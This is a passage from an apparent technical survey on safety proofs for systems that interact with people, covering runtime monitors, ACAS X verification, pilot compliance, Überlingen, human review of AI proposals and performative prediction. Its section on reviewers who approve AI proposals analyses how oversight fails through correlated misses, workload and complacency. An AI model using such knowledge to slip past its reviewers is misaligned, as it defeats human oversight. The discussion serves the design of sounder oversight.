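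The advantage appears when she is really going to a third place, midway between the two goals. In simulation, a robot using the ordinary Bayesian forecast collided with her because it gave too little probability to the ground in between. The fan covers that ground, so the robot using it went round her. Tests with a real wheeled robot and a walking participant gave similar results.

The guarantee requires that every action likely enough to pass the cut-off for the real person also passes it under the robot's current estimate. The set then contains every place she can reach through such actions, even if the estimated probabilities are wrong. This is a much weaker assumption than an accurate model, but it is still an assumption about the real person. The guarantee also doesn't cover actions below the cut-off. In the example, a woman who fitted the model perfectly would step in one of the dropped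 directions about 8 per cent of the time, and anyone who remembers that she left her keys behind will turn round.

### What a monitor and a fallback have to satisfy

Instead of widening a forecast, a monitor can hand control to a verified backup controller, as the first section mentioned. For a proof to cover a departure, the monitor must be able to observe it, a safe state must exist, and the times must add up:

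time to detect + time to compute + time to reach the safe state ≤ time from the first visible sign to harm

In simulation, Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues needed about 0.15 s to forecast each person's movement and 0.23 s to make a plan. Adding 0.2 s for the warning gives 0.58 s. A person walking at a normal pace covers 0.8 m in that time, before the robot has begun to move out of the way.

Detection can take much longer than 0.2 s. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) treat the updating rule as a dynamical system, with the current estimate as its state and the person's actions as its input. A solver can then find the shortest time in which any behaviour could make the software 90 per cent confident that its model doesn't fit. In a simulated bookshop, with no initial leaning either way, this minimum ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 s, depending on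 where the person was standing. More initial trust in the model lengthened it. The delay was longest in cramped corners, where the few routes open to the person looked much the same whether or not she was heading for the door. The paper recommends that robots be more careful there.

The same method gives the longest time available to learn what somebody intends. In a simulated test, a car turned left at a junction while an oncoming driver might either go straight on or turn. The car guarded against both possibilities until a chosen moment, then only against the one it had settled on. When that moment came after a third of a second, and the car initially favoured neither possibility, the two cars overlapped by 0.76 m on average at their closest. When it came at the computed longest learning time, they stayed 0.55 m apart on average. The car also ended up nearer its destination than one that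 guarded against both possibilities throughout. But the distances varied by more than their average, so the average doesn't show that every run was safe.

Regaining trust also takes time. Bansal and colleagues start with a 90 per cent probability that a person is moving at random, and find that she must walk nearly straight for between 3.2 and 11.2 s before the software's probability that she isn't reaches 90 per cent. During that time, the robot has to stay out of the way of a person who is behaving normally.

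Detecting a problem doesn't help if the system has nothing safe to do next. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that when an AI system flags an unsafe input, it needs a response that also keeps the later steps of the interaction safe. Ma and colleagues want the system to check, before it acts, that its observations are fresh, its model applies and a backup is feasible. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues' robot lacked such a backup. If its planner couldn't find a collision-free path within a tenth of a second, the robot continued along the previous one. That path was safe only according to a forecast that had just gone out of date, whereas the old plan that Pek's car falls back on has been verified.

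### Sudden acts, patient deceivers and missing safe states

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence Based Human Predictions*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a bee that flies into the room, after which nobody can say where the person will go. Half a second's delay in noticing the change matters little for a quadcopter moving at 0.25 m/s some distance away, but it can matter a great deal for a car. In the earlier example, a car passing 2 m from somebody who can run at 2.5 m/s could drive at 2.1 m/s if it reacted as soon as she moved, and only at 0.7 m/s if it first waited 0.2 s for a warning. Monitoring therefore can't relax the worst-case limit at close range. It helps with departures that develop slowly, such as a walker drifting off the pavement while reading her phone. A designer can use worst-case sets for the next second or so and the monitored forecast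 beyond that.

The delay depends on how soon her movement looks odd, so faster computers won't remove it. Someone walking moves less than 5 cm between two frames of a camera that takes 30 a second, and an error in tracking her can easily be as large.

A person who wants to mislead the robot can exploit the updating rule. Suppose an ordinary act has a likelihood of 0.5 if the model fits and 0.2 if it doesn't, and she behaves ordinarily for ten seconds. After those 100 observations, it takes about 41 odd acts to raise the probability that the model has stopped fitting to one half, which means four seconds instead of a fraction of a second. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the probabilities drift slowly back towards equality, so that old observations count for less. That limits how much trust anyone can build up, but she can still choose acts that are equally likely whether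 or not the model fits. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues computed the walk that would hide a person's goal for longest, and it was a zigzag. Even their longest learning times assume that she never does anything too unlikely for her true goal, because otherwise she might never reveal it. A deceptive opponent, covered in a later section, needn't keep to that limit.

Stopping isn't always safe either. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a humanoid robot carrying a load over possibly slippery ground may have to shift its weight before it can wait. They also warn that a car that keeps waiting at a junction can cause deadlock or provoke other drivers into less predictable behaviour. A robot halfway through lifting a patient out of bed can neither let go nor hold her up indefinitely. Its fallback might be to lower her over ten seconds, and the proof would have to cover everything she could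 do in that time, including whatever set off the warning. When a machine can't reach a safe state alone, designers often hand control to a human operator, and the proof then depends on how that person responds.

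## Operators whose response is part of the proof

When a machine hands control to a person, or advises a pilot who does the flying, that person becomes part of the system, and the safety proof relies on her acting correctly and in time. An operator can therefore invalidate the proof's guarantee by doing nothing, whereas a pedestrian does so by acting outside the envelope the proof assumes for her. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good case to study because researchers have both proved theorems about it and measured what pilots do.

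### How long a pilot may take

Large passenger aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When another aircraft gets too close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but never to turn. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems can coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X, which looks up its advisories in a very large table. Its designers computed the table from a Markov decision process that balances the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary advisories.

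Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, tested this table against a proof. They count two aircraft as colliding if they come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. They assume that the pilot starts to comply within 5 s and accelerates at *g*/4 or more, where *g* is gravitational acceleration. For an advisory that strengthens an earlier one, they assume 3 s and *g*/3, because pilots typically comply better with those.

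To check a climb advisory, they compute the lowest path that a compliant pilot could fly. Suppose she responds at once, starting at vertical speed *v* and accelerating at *a* until she reaches the advised speed *v*_f. Her height after *t* seconds is then:

*h*(*t*) = *vt* + ½*at*² while she is accelerating

*h*(*t*) = *v*_f *t* − (*v*_f − *v*)² / 2*a* afterwards

The pilot may climb faster than this but not more slowly. The advisory is safe if, at every future moment, the other aircraft is either more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below this path.

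Suppose a pilot is flying level and is advised to climb at 1,500 ft per minute. If she responds at once, she is 100 ft higher after about 5.6 s. If she flies level for 5 s first, reaching that height takes 10.6 s. But the model also allows her to accelerate up or down at *g*/3 during the delay. If she pushes the nose down for all 5 s, she needs about 30 s to get 100 ft above her starting height. In that time, two airliners flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, close a gap of about 14 km.

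Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no collision can happen if every advisory meets the safety condition. The current advisory stays safe however long the pilot follows it, and the system may switch only to another advisory that meets the condition. The system therefore always has a safe option, like Pek's car, which always keeps a verified emergency manoeuvre.

They then compared the condition with the table's advice at 648.6 billion points. With an assumed 3 s delay, the table's advice failed the condition at 2.3 per cent of the points, although a different advisory would have met it. The other 97.7 per cent include situations that no advisory could resolve, so not all of them are safe. The count also gives rare and common situations equal weight, so 2.3 per cent is not a probability of collision.

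Some of the failures were real defects. In one, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 ft per minute towards another that was 1,200 ft higher and descending equally fast. Without advice, they would have crossed altitudes well before they met. The table's advice, "do not climb", levelled the first aircraft off and put it on a collision course. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers began to correct.

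Other failures were false alarms, because the model assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X would often have corrected it later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) also accepts an advisory if a later one can make it safe. The model also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game because earlier analyses severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, but an advisory still works only if the pilot follows it.

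### What pilots do

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 s. The advisories came from a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace, covering over nine million flight hours.

Industry guidance compares the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 s with the speed the advisory requires. By this measure, pilots followed only 38 per cent of the advisories that Michalski and Drozdowski could assess. The test is too strict, since a pilot in level flight who reacts after 5 s and accelerates at *g*/4 needs 8.1 s to reach 1,500 ft per minute. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second measure that uses the proof's 5 s delay and *g*/4 acceleration, with a tolerance of 300 ft per minute.

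| Response after 8 s | Climb | Descend | Level off | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 29% | 34% | 65% | 55% |
| Right direction, too weak | 41% | 35% | 28% | 31% |
| None | 24% | 23% | 2% | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Responses to strengthened or changed advisories were not obviously better. In 29 cases a new advisory to climb or descend replaced an earlier one, and by the strict measure pilots followed nine of the new advisories. The sample is small, but it does not support the proof's assumption of a faster and firmer response.

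The radar updated only every 4 s, so some of these classifications will be wrong. A weak response may also still be enough to avoid a collision. Michalski and Drozdowski didn't study why pilots failed to comply. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, earlier estimates of the share of advisories that pilots don't follow ranged from 1 to 35 per cent.

The second measure gives a rough value for δ, the probability that the pilot leaves the envelope. An excessive climb goes against the industry guidance but stays within the envelope, because the proof sets only a minimum. Pilots leave the envelope when their response is weak, absent or opposite, which happens in 41 per cent of advisories. With about one initial advisory every 7,200 flight hours, a pilot leaves the envelope roughly once in 17,000 hours.

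Mid-air collisions are far rarer than that, because most advisories concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. Many level-off advisories, for example, occur when a fast-climbing aircraft is about to level off as planned, 1,000 ft below another. So the bound ε + δ is true but far too loose to describe the safety of air travel.

One remedy is to rely less on the pilot. Airbus describes functions that help crews follow advisories through the autopilot and flight director, and that reduce the number of advisories in congested airspace. The airline association IATA planned to add the second measure to its data dashboard in 2025 so that airlines could monitor their own crews.

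### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, BFU, the German accident investigators, 2004).

Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 ft. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 ft, and they began to do so within 7 s, according to Learmount in FlightGlobal. During the descent, TCAS issued an advisory to climb. One crew member pointed this out, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, which may have confirmed their decision. They also ignored a later advisory to climb faster. The Boeing's crew had immediately followed their own advisory to descend.

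The two crews' options give four combinations:

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Apart | Apart |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Both descend together | Apart, if there is time |

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the other crew followed the controller. The controller's plan could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS plan would have worked if both crews had followed it.

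FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found the international regulations ambiguous about whether TCAS or the controller took priority, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. A guide for pilots called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could take to mean that the controller had priority. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air traffic service, whose controller was handling both aircraft.

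EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (November 2002) told pilots to follow the advisory and notify the controller as soon as possible. According to *Überlingen*, an article on the website of the aviation company MiGFlug, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its regulations a year later so that an advisory takes precedence over the controller. The radar figures above date from long after that change, so a clear rule was not enough to ensure full compliance.

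### Searching a task for errors

Analysts can look for combinations like the one at Überlingen before an accident happens. They write a *formal task model*, which describes an operator's job as a set of steps with conditions for starting, repeating and finishing each one. They combine the task model with models of the machine and its surroundings, and a model checker searches every sequence the combined model allows for one that breaks the safety specification. To cover mistakes, they let the modelled operator skip, repeat or swap steps. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's 2013 review of formal verification in human-automation interaction describes this approach and ways to check interfaces for usability and *mode confusion*.

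Mode confusion happens when an operator thinks a machine is in one mode but it is in another. To find it, an analyst can model the operator's beliefs as a small state machine that runs alongside the real one, and search for states where the believed mode differs from the actual one. TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, has a mode in which it warns of nearby traffic but never issues a resolution advisory. The display still shows traffic in this mode, so a crew might not notice that they will get no resolution advisories. A model containing only this mode, the normal mode and the display would be enough to find the problem.

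It wouldn't show how often the problem occurs. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 of 122,068 airline flights over 14 days, or 0.6 per cent, were in this mode. They believe most were due to crews selecting the wrong mode, although equipment faults probably explain cases that lasted several days on the same aircraft.

Another limitation is the number of possible errors. A task with 30 steps, any of which the operator might skip, has over a billion variants. If analysts consider at most two skipped steps, only 466 variants remain, which is easy to check, but the guarantee doesn't cover runs with three or more skips. If people skip each step 1 per cent of the time, independently, about one run in 300 falls outside the guarantee. The true rate could be higher, because skips are more likely to occur together when someone is tired or in a hurry. The model also leaves out any error the analyst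 hasn't thought of, such as obeying a different person.

### People who approve an AI system's proposals

The same problem arises when an AI system proposes actions and a person must approve them. Suppose the system makes a harmful proposal 1 per cent of the time, and a reviewer would miss a fault in 10 per cent of cases. Multiplying these figures implies that harmful proposals get through 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is correct only if the system's errors and the reviewer's misses are independent.

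They probably aren't, because a case that is hard for the system may also be hard for the reviewer. Suppose 10 per cent of cases are hard. In these, the system is wrong 9.1 per cent of the time and the reviewer would miss 73 per cent of faults. In the remaining cases the figures are 0.1 and 3 per cent. The averages are still 1 and 10 per cent, but 0.67 per cent of all proposals are now harmful and approved, almost seven times as many as before. Adding more reviewers helps much less than the simple multiplication predicts:

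| Reviewers | Harmful proposals approved, if independent | If the same cases are hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.35% |

Without evidence about how errors and misses are related, the only sound bound is the smaller of their two probabilities:

P(error and miss) ≤ min { P(error), P(miss) }

In this example the smaller one is the system's own error rate of 1 per cent, so the reviewer doesn't improve the proved bound. To improve it, the designer needs the reviewer's miss rate on the faults that this system makes.

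Workload also limits the catch rate. If a proper check takes 5 minutes, a reviewer can do 96 in an eight-hour day. If she receives 400 proposals a day and picks which to check at random, she can expect to catch at most 24 per cent of the faults, however skilled she is. Trust can lower the rate further. If one proposal in a thousand is faulty, she could check carefully for two weeks and find nothing, and may then understandably become less careful.

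Designers can measure the catch rate by planting known faults among the real proposals. By the 3/*n* rule, a reviewer working at her normal load, without knowing which proposals are tests, would have to catch about 300 planted faults in a row to support a miss rate below 1 per cent. But the test can't include the kinds of fault that everyone overlooks, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

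## When behaviour depends on the system's own policy

Behaviour is *policy-dependent* when it changes with the system's policy. For example, a reviewer may check less carefully because the system is almost always right, or a pedestrian may step into the road because she has learned that automated cars stop. A behavioural model can match every recorded encounter and still be wrong about how people will behave around the system in the proof, because the recordings show how they behaved around a different policy.

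### A simulator that is right about one policy

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this problem to argue against proving a car safe by simulation. Suppose engineers have checked a simulator against real traffic while the car was running a policy *π*, and the simulated and real accident probabilities differ by less than one in a billion. They then switch to a new policy *π*′. With a probability of one in a hundred million, *π*′ makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The car never did this under *π*, so nobody has tested how the simulated drivers respond to it, and the simulated drivers may keep driving normally. The simulated accident rate can then be close to zero while the real rate is ten times the allowed rate of one in a billion.

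This shows only that the error is possible, though Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think it rather likely that a simulator would leave out the odd manoeuvre. They conclude that validating a simulator of human drivers is even harder than building a safe car. They worry less about sensing, because they think engineers can alter recorded images to account for how a car's actions change what its cameras see. That method can't supply a reaction that no recording contains.

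The more the new policy differs from the old one, the less of the old evidence carries over. Suppose that, in any situation, *π*′ takes no action more than *k* times as often as *π* did, and that people react only to what they see the car do. For an encounter with one decision, the probability of harm under *π*′ is at most *k* times the probability under *π*. With *n* decisions the limit rises to *k*^*n* times, so if *k* is 1.1, ten decisions can make harm up to about 2.6 times as likely. If *π*′ takes an action that *π* never took, such as the odd manoeuvre, there is no such limit. Engineers can therefore reuse evidence for small adjustments to a tested policy, but not for new kinds of action.

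People also react to a car's reputation, which the calculation leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues' world model depends on the state and the action, but not on the policy. It can easily represent a driver who brakes when the car pulls out. To represent a neighbourhood that has learned over six months that the car always gives way, it needs a state that includes what people expect of the car.

### Seeing an action and making it happen

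Recordings can mislead a planner even about common driving actions. Suppose one driver is waiting to enter a roundabout while another is already going round. In 700 of 1,000 recorded encounters, the circulating driver slowed down and the waiting driver entered. In the other 300, she kept going and he waited. The circulating driver yielded every time a car entered, so a model trained on these recordings predicts that she will yield whenever a car enters. A robot that relies on this prediction and always enters will meet a driver who does not intend to yield in about 300 of every 1,000 such encounters. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) illustrates the problem with the same proportions, a predicted yielding rate of 100 per cent and a real rate of 70 per cent.

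The theory of causality, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, separates *seeing* an action from *doing* it. Let *c* stand for what the circulating driver was already going to do:

P(yield | enter) = Σ P(yield | enter, *c*) × P(*c* | enter)

P(yield | do(enter)) = Σ P(yield | enter, *c*) × P(*c*)

The first line is a *conditional* prediction and the second an *interventional* one, and they differ only in the last factor. In the recordings, cars entered only in front of drivers who were slowing down, but the robot meets such drivers just 70 per cent of the time.

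The second line also needs the probability that a driver who meant to keep going will brake if a car enters anyway. The recordings contain no such case. Some of the 300 would surely brake, so the true value of the second line is between 70 and 100 per cent, but only an experiment could narrow it down. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says a useful world model should predict how the surroundings change under intervention, as well as which observations occur together.

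### Planners that expect others to give way

A car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles drives defensively and may wait a long time for a gap. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, describe a planner that takes people's reactions into account. It picks the robot's actions *u*_R to maximise the robot's reward *R*_R, on the assumption that the human driver replies with the actions *u*_H that maximise hers:

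*u*_R = argmax *R*_R(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H(*x*, *u*_R)), where *u*_H(*x*, *u*_R) = argmax *R*_H(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H)

The driver's reward *R*_H is learned by inverse reinforcement learning. Without any programmed signals, the planner merged in front of drivers to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that they would go first. A user study suggested that it could produce such reactions in real people.

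This planner avoids the roundabout mistake because it calculates how the driver would respond to a chosen action, instead of looking up which actions occurred together. But the equation assumes the driver knows the robot's whole plan from the start, while a real driver learns of it only as it happens. Suppose the robot merges at 25 m/s, 15 m in front of a driver travelling at 30 m/s. If she knows the plan and responds immediately, she needs to brake at about 0.8 m/s². If she takes 1.5 s to react, she needs about 1.7 m/s², which is still gentle. If she looks at her phone for 3 s, she hits the robot. A safety proof for this manoeuvre would need the probability that she is looking away.

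Newer driving software often uses neural networks that forecast other road users' paths from the robot's intended path. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the query as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Tang and colleagues show that such networks can make the same assumption, that the human knows the robot's plan in advance. They simulated two cars, each starting 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human drives at 8 m/s, and the robot accelerates hard from 5 m/s to 10 m/s. The conditional forecast was that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the researchers simulated the robot carrying out this plan 10,000 times, the human sometimes didn't yield, and when she did, she slowed down much later than forecast.

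This happens because the simulation gives priority to the car that is closer in time to the crossing point. If the human keeps to 8 m/s, she has priority for the first 0.75 s. When she loses it, she is 9 m from the crossing point and must brake at at least 3.6 m/s² to stop before it. The conditional forecast lets her start braking earlier because it includes the robot's whole acceleration, including the part that hasn't happened yet.

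Tang and colleagues looked for the same fault in Trajectron++, a published forecasting network, using the nuScenes driving dataset. They split six seconds of the robot's path into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of other people's movements over the first two seconds. Nothing the robot does later can affect those two seconds, so the second and third parts should contribute nothing, but each contributed about a third as much as the first. When the researchers removed an input channel that summarised the robot's whole path, the contributions of the later parts fell to practically zero.

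Removing the channel also worsened the network's score, which measured how probable it had made the true paths. The original network beat a version with no access to the robot's path by 13.4 per cent, while the corrected one beat it by only 4.8 per cent. Drivers in recordings react to each other, so what one does later is a clue to what another did earlier, and a network that uses this clue scores better on recordings. On the road the robot chooses its own path, so its planned path no longer provides that clue. Tang and colleagues didn't measure how often relying on it would cause a crash, which would take tests on the road. They recommend checking for the fault before comparing scores, and adding a detector that warns when a plan looks unlike anything in the training data.

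Robots can also collect the missing evidence themselves. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of Sadigh's planner, in which a robot inches forward at a junction to test whether the driver in front of it will yield. If she doesn't, the robot can still stop.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Robert Lucas described this problem in economics in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). He argued that a model fitted to past behaviour can't predict the effects of a new policy, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. In past data, for example, unemployment was often low when inflation was high. If a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages, and the pattern no longer holds.

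The usual remedy is to model what a policy doesn't change, such as what people want and the means they have, and to derive their behaviour from that. A modeller would start from the pedestrian's wish to cross soon and unhurt, and work out how often she would step in front of a car that always stops. The prediction can then change with the policy, but its accuracy depends on how well the model describes what she wants.

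A published forecast can change people's behaviour, just as a policy can. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election predictions the same year, asked whether such a forecast can ever be right. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, but some voters back the underdog, so she loses 0.3 points for every point the forecast puts her above 50. If a pollster publishes 52 per cent, she will get 51.4 per cent, but a forecast of about 51.5 per cent will be right.

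Both papers prove that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. For a vote share, the result can't be lower than a published forecast of 0 per cent or higher than one of 100 per cent, so some forecast in that range must equal the result it produces.

If people's behaviour changes abruptly as a forecast changes, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once people respond to it. Suppose every driver takes the motorway when an app gives a jam less than a 50 per cent chance, and avoids it otherwise. Any forecast below 50 per cent then causes a jam, and any other forecast prevents one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with this structure. If the forecast is repeatedly corrected to match the latest outcome, it will switch between 0 and 100 per cent forever.

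### Retraining after every deployment

Engineers usually deal with changing behaviour by collecting new data and refitting the model. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. They write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data produced by deploying a model with parameters *θ*. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best possible fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining changes nothing.

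Their main theorem uses three numbers. The *sensitivity* *s* limits how far the distribution moves when *θ* changes by one unit. The loss function, which scores the model's errors, supplies the other two. Its *strong convexity* *γ* is the least curvature it has, so a high value means that the loss rises steeply away from the best model. Its *smoothness* *L* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Retraining two different models brings them closer together, or pushes them apart, by a factor of at most *sL*/*γ*. Retraining therefore settles on a single stable model if

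*s* < *γ*/*L*

Suppose that pedestrians react to an automated car as follows:

share who step out = 0.05 + 0.6 × share the car plans for

A car that plans for more people stepping out drives more gently, and people learn that it is safe to cross in front of it. Engineers find that 5 per cent of people step out in front of a car that plans for nobody to do so, and they prove a new version safe at that rate. After deployment the rate is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 8 per cent. They redo the proof for 8 per cent, and the rate rises to 9.8 per cent. The table continues this process, and its last two columns show the same process with a slope of 1.2 instead of 0.6.

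| Version | Planned for (slope 0.6) | Actual | Planned for (slope 1.2) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 9.8% | 11.0% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 11.5% | 26.8% | 37.2% |
| 8 | 12.3% | 12.4% | 82.5% | 100% |

With a slope of 0.6, the rate settles at 12.5 per cent, because 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.125. Until then, more people step out under each version than its proof allowed for. With a slope of 1.2, each increase in the planned share causes a larger increase in the actual share, and the process stops only when everybody steps out.

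The theorem gives the same dividing line. If the engineers fit the share by least squares, *γ* and *L* are both 2, so retraining settles when the sensitivity (here, the slope) is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the theorem's conditions is not met. When the data are limited, their theorem requires a sensitivity below half of *γ*/*L*, a condition the example does not meet. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining settles under a somewhat weaker condition when it uses data from the last two deployments instead of only the last one.

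A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. At the stable prediction of 12.5 per cent, the average squared error is 0.109. If the car planned for nobody to step out, only 5 per cent of people would, and the error would be 0.05. The most accurate car therefore frightens people off the road and has no plan for those who step out anyway. Retraining can also settle on a model that does very badly on the loss it is meant to minimise. In an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that look for stable points converge on the model with the highest loss.

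Organisations that can influence people can also make a model accurate by changing how those people behave. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes how an internet platform can push its users towards whatever it predicted they would do. Good accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a model describes how people would behave without that influence.

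### Proofs that allow for the reaction

A safety proof needs only an upper limit on the share of people who step out, as long as that limit still holds once the car is on the road. In the example, a planned share *p* works if 0.05 + 0.6*p* is no greater than *p*, which is true when *p* is at least 12.5 per cent. If the car plans for 20 per cent, 17 per cent will step out. Engineers who knew the slope could therefore deploy a valid proof the first time, without going through the invalid versions in the table.

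Estimating the slope is the hard part, because it takes data from at least two policies. The first two cars had planned shares 5 points apart and rates of 5 and 8 per cent. If the engineers have only these two rates, an error of one point in either changes the slope by 0.2. With a slope of 0.8, the car would have to plan for 25 per cent, with 0.9 for 50 per cent, and with 0.95 or more for everybody.

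Physical limits avoid the problem, since a pedestrian's top running speed doesn't depend on the car's policy. The traffic rules that Pek uses to shrink his reachable sets are less reliable, because people may break them more often around a car that always stops.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal prediction to account for how other agents react to the robot. The circles that conformal prediction puts around predicted positions are valid only if future errors come from the same distribution as past ones, which stops being true when the robot starts to drive differently.

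Their robot therefore learns in rounds. It starts with a radius *r* that is large enough for any policy it might use. After many runs, the recorded errors give a radius *q* that would have been enough for the current policy. The next radius, *r*′, has to cover *q* plus the furthest that people's paths could shift because of the change in policy. That shift is at most *κ* metres for each metre by which the radius changes:

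*r*′ ≥ *q* + *κ* × |*r*′ − *r*|

If *q* is smaller than *r*, the smallest radius that satisfies this is (*q* + *κr*) / (1 + *κ*). In a simulation of one quadcopter among five others, *κ* was 0.6 and the first radius was 8 m. In the first round, *q* was about 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.82 m. After five updates, the radius was about 1 m.

A simulation of a car and a pedestrian shows why the allowance is necessary. The pedestrian moves away when the car comes close, but the forecaster doesn't account for this. When the circle is wide, the car keeps its distance and barely disturbs her, so the forecast errors are small. If the planner uses those errors as the new radius without the allowance, the car drives closer and she moves out of the circle. In the early rounds, the circle contained her path in almost none of the runs, against a target of 90 per cent. Leaving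 the circle isn't a collision, but it invalidates the guarantee. With the allowance, the circle met the target and its radius settled at about 0.78 m.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each new radius is valid with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the starting radius is valid and *κ* is right. Over 20 rounds, a 5 per cent chance of error per round could add up to a 64 per cent chance of at least one invalid radius. The formula for the new radius requires *κ* to be below 1, and the proof that the radius settles requires *κ* to be below a third. The radius for the quadcopters settled with *κ* at 0.6, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for *κ* above a third.

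The method also needs a lot of data. For a permitted failure rate *α*, its statistical correction needs more than 1.5/*α*² runs in every round, or over 150 runs for 10 per cent, 15,000 for 1 per cent and 1.5 trillion for one in a million. A sharper correction based on the largest recorded error could reduce this to about 3/*α*, but a failure rate of one in a million would still need about three million runs after every change of policy.

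The assumption about *κ* is harder to defend for people than for quadcopters. It requires each person's path to change only slightly when the car's path changes slightly, but a pedestrian who would cross in front of a car 3 s away may wait if it is 2.9 s away. Perdomo and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the distribution over the whole population changes gradually. This can hold even if each person switches abruptly between crossing and waiting, as long as people switch at different points. The weaker assumption is enough for their retraining theorem, but the conformal guarantee relies on the stronger one.

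Both theories also assume that the same policy always produces the same behaviour. This fails for people who are still getting used to an automated car, because their behaviour changes while the car's policy stays the same. An estimate of how often people step out in front of the car, made in its first month, may be too low by its second year.

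## How people have changed their behaviour around automated systems

To prove that a system is safe when people react to it, engineers need to know how strongly people react. Most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, which share public roads with people who can see them and have often heard about them.

### The crosswalk game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study how pedestrians would behave around self-driving cars. It starts from "chicken", a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary for general readers, explains that pedestrians today usually give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is neither, and it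 obeys the law, so a pedestrian who knows this gains by stepping out, provided the car has room to stop.

If being hit is 10,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as waiting, she should step out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below one in 10,000. She therefore waits if one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, but crosses if one automated car in 100,000 would.

The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that this assumes she can tell which cars are automated. If she can, her behaviour changes as soon as the first one arrives. Otherwise, she faces the average risk of all the cars on the road, and with these numbers she keeps waiting until about 91 per cent of them are automated. Driverless taxis have conspicuous sensors, so the first case is closer to the present.

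Millard-Ball expects automated cars to be slow in dense cities as a result. Planners could put up fences and punish jaywalkers, or give more of the street to pedestrians. When UC Santa Cruz's magazine article *Driving change* appeared, he had not yet tried stepping in front of an automated car.

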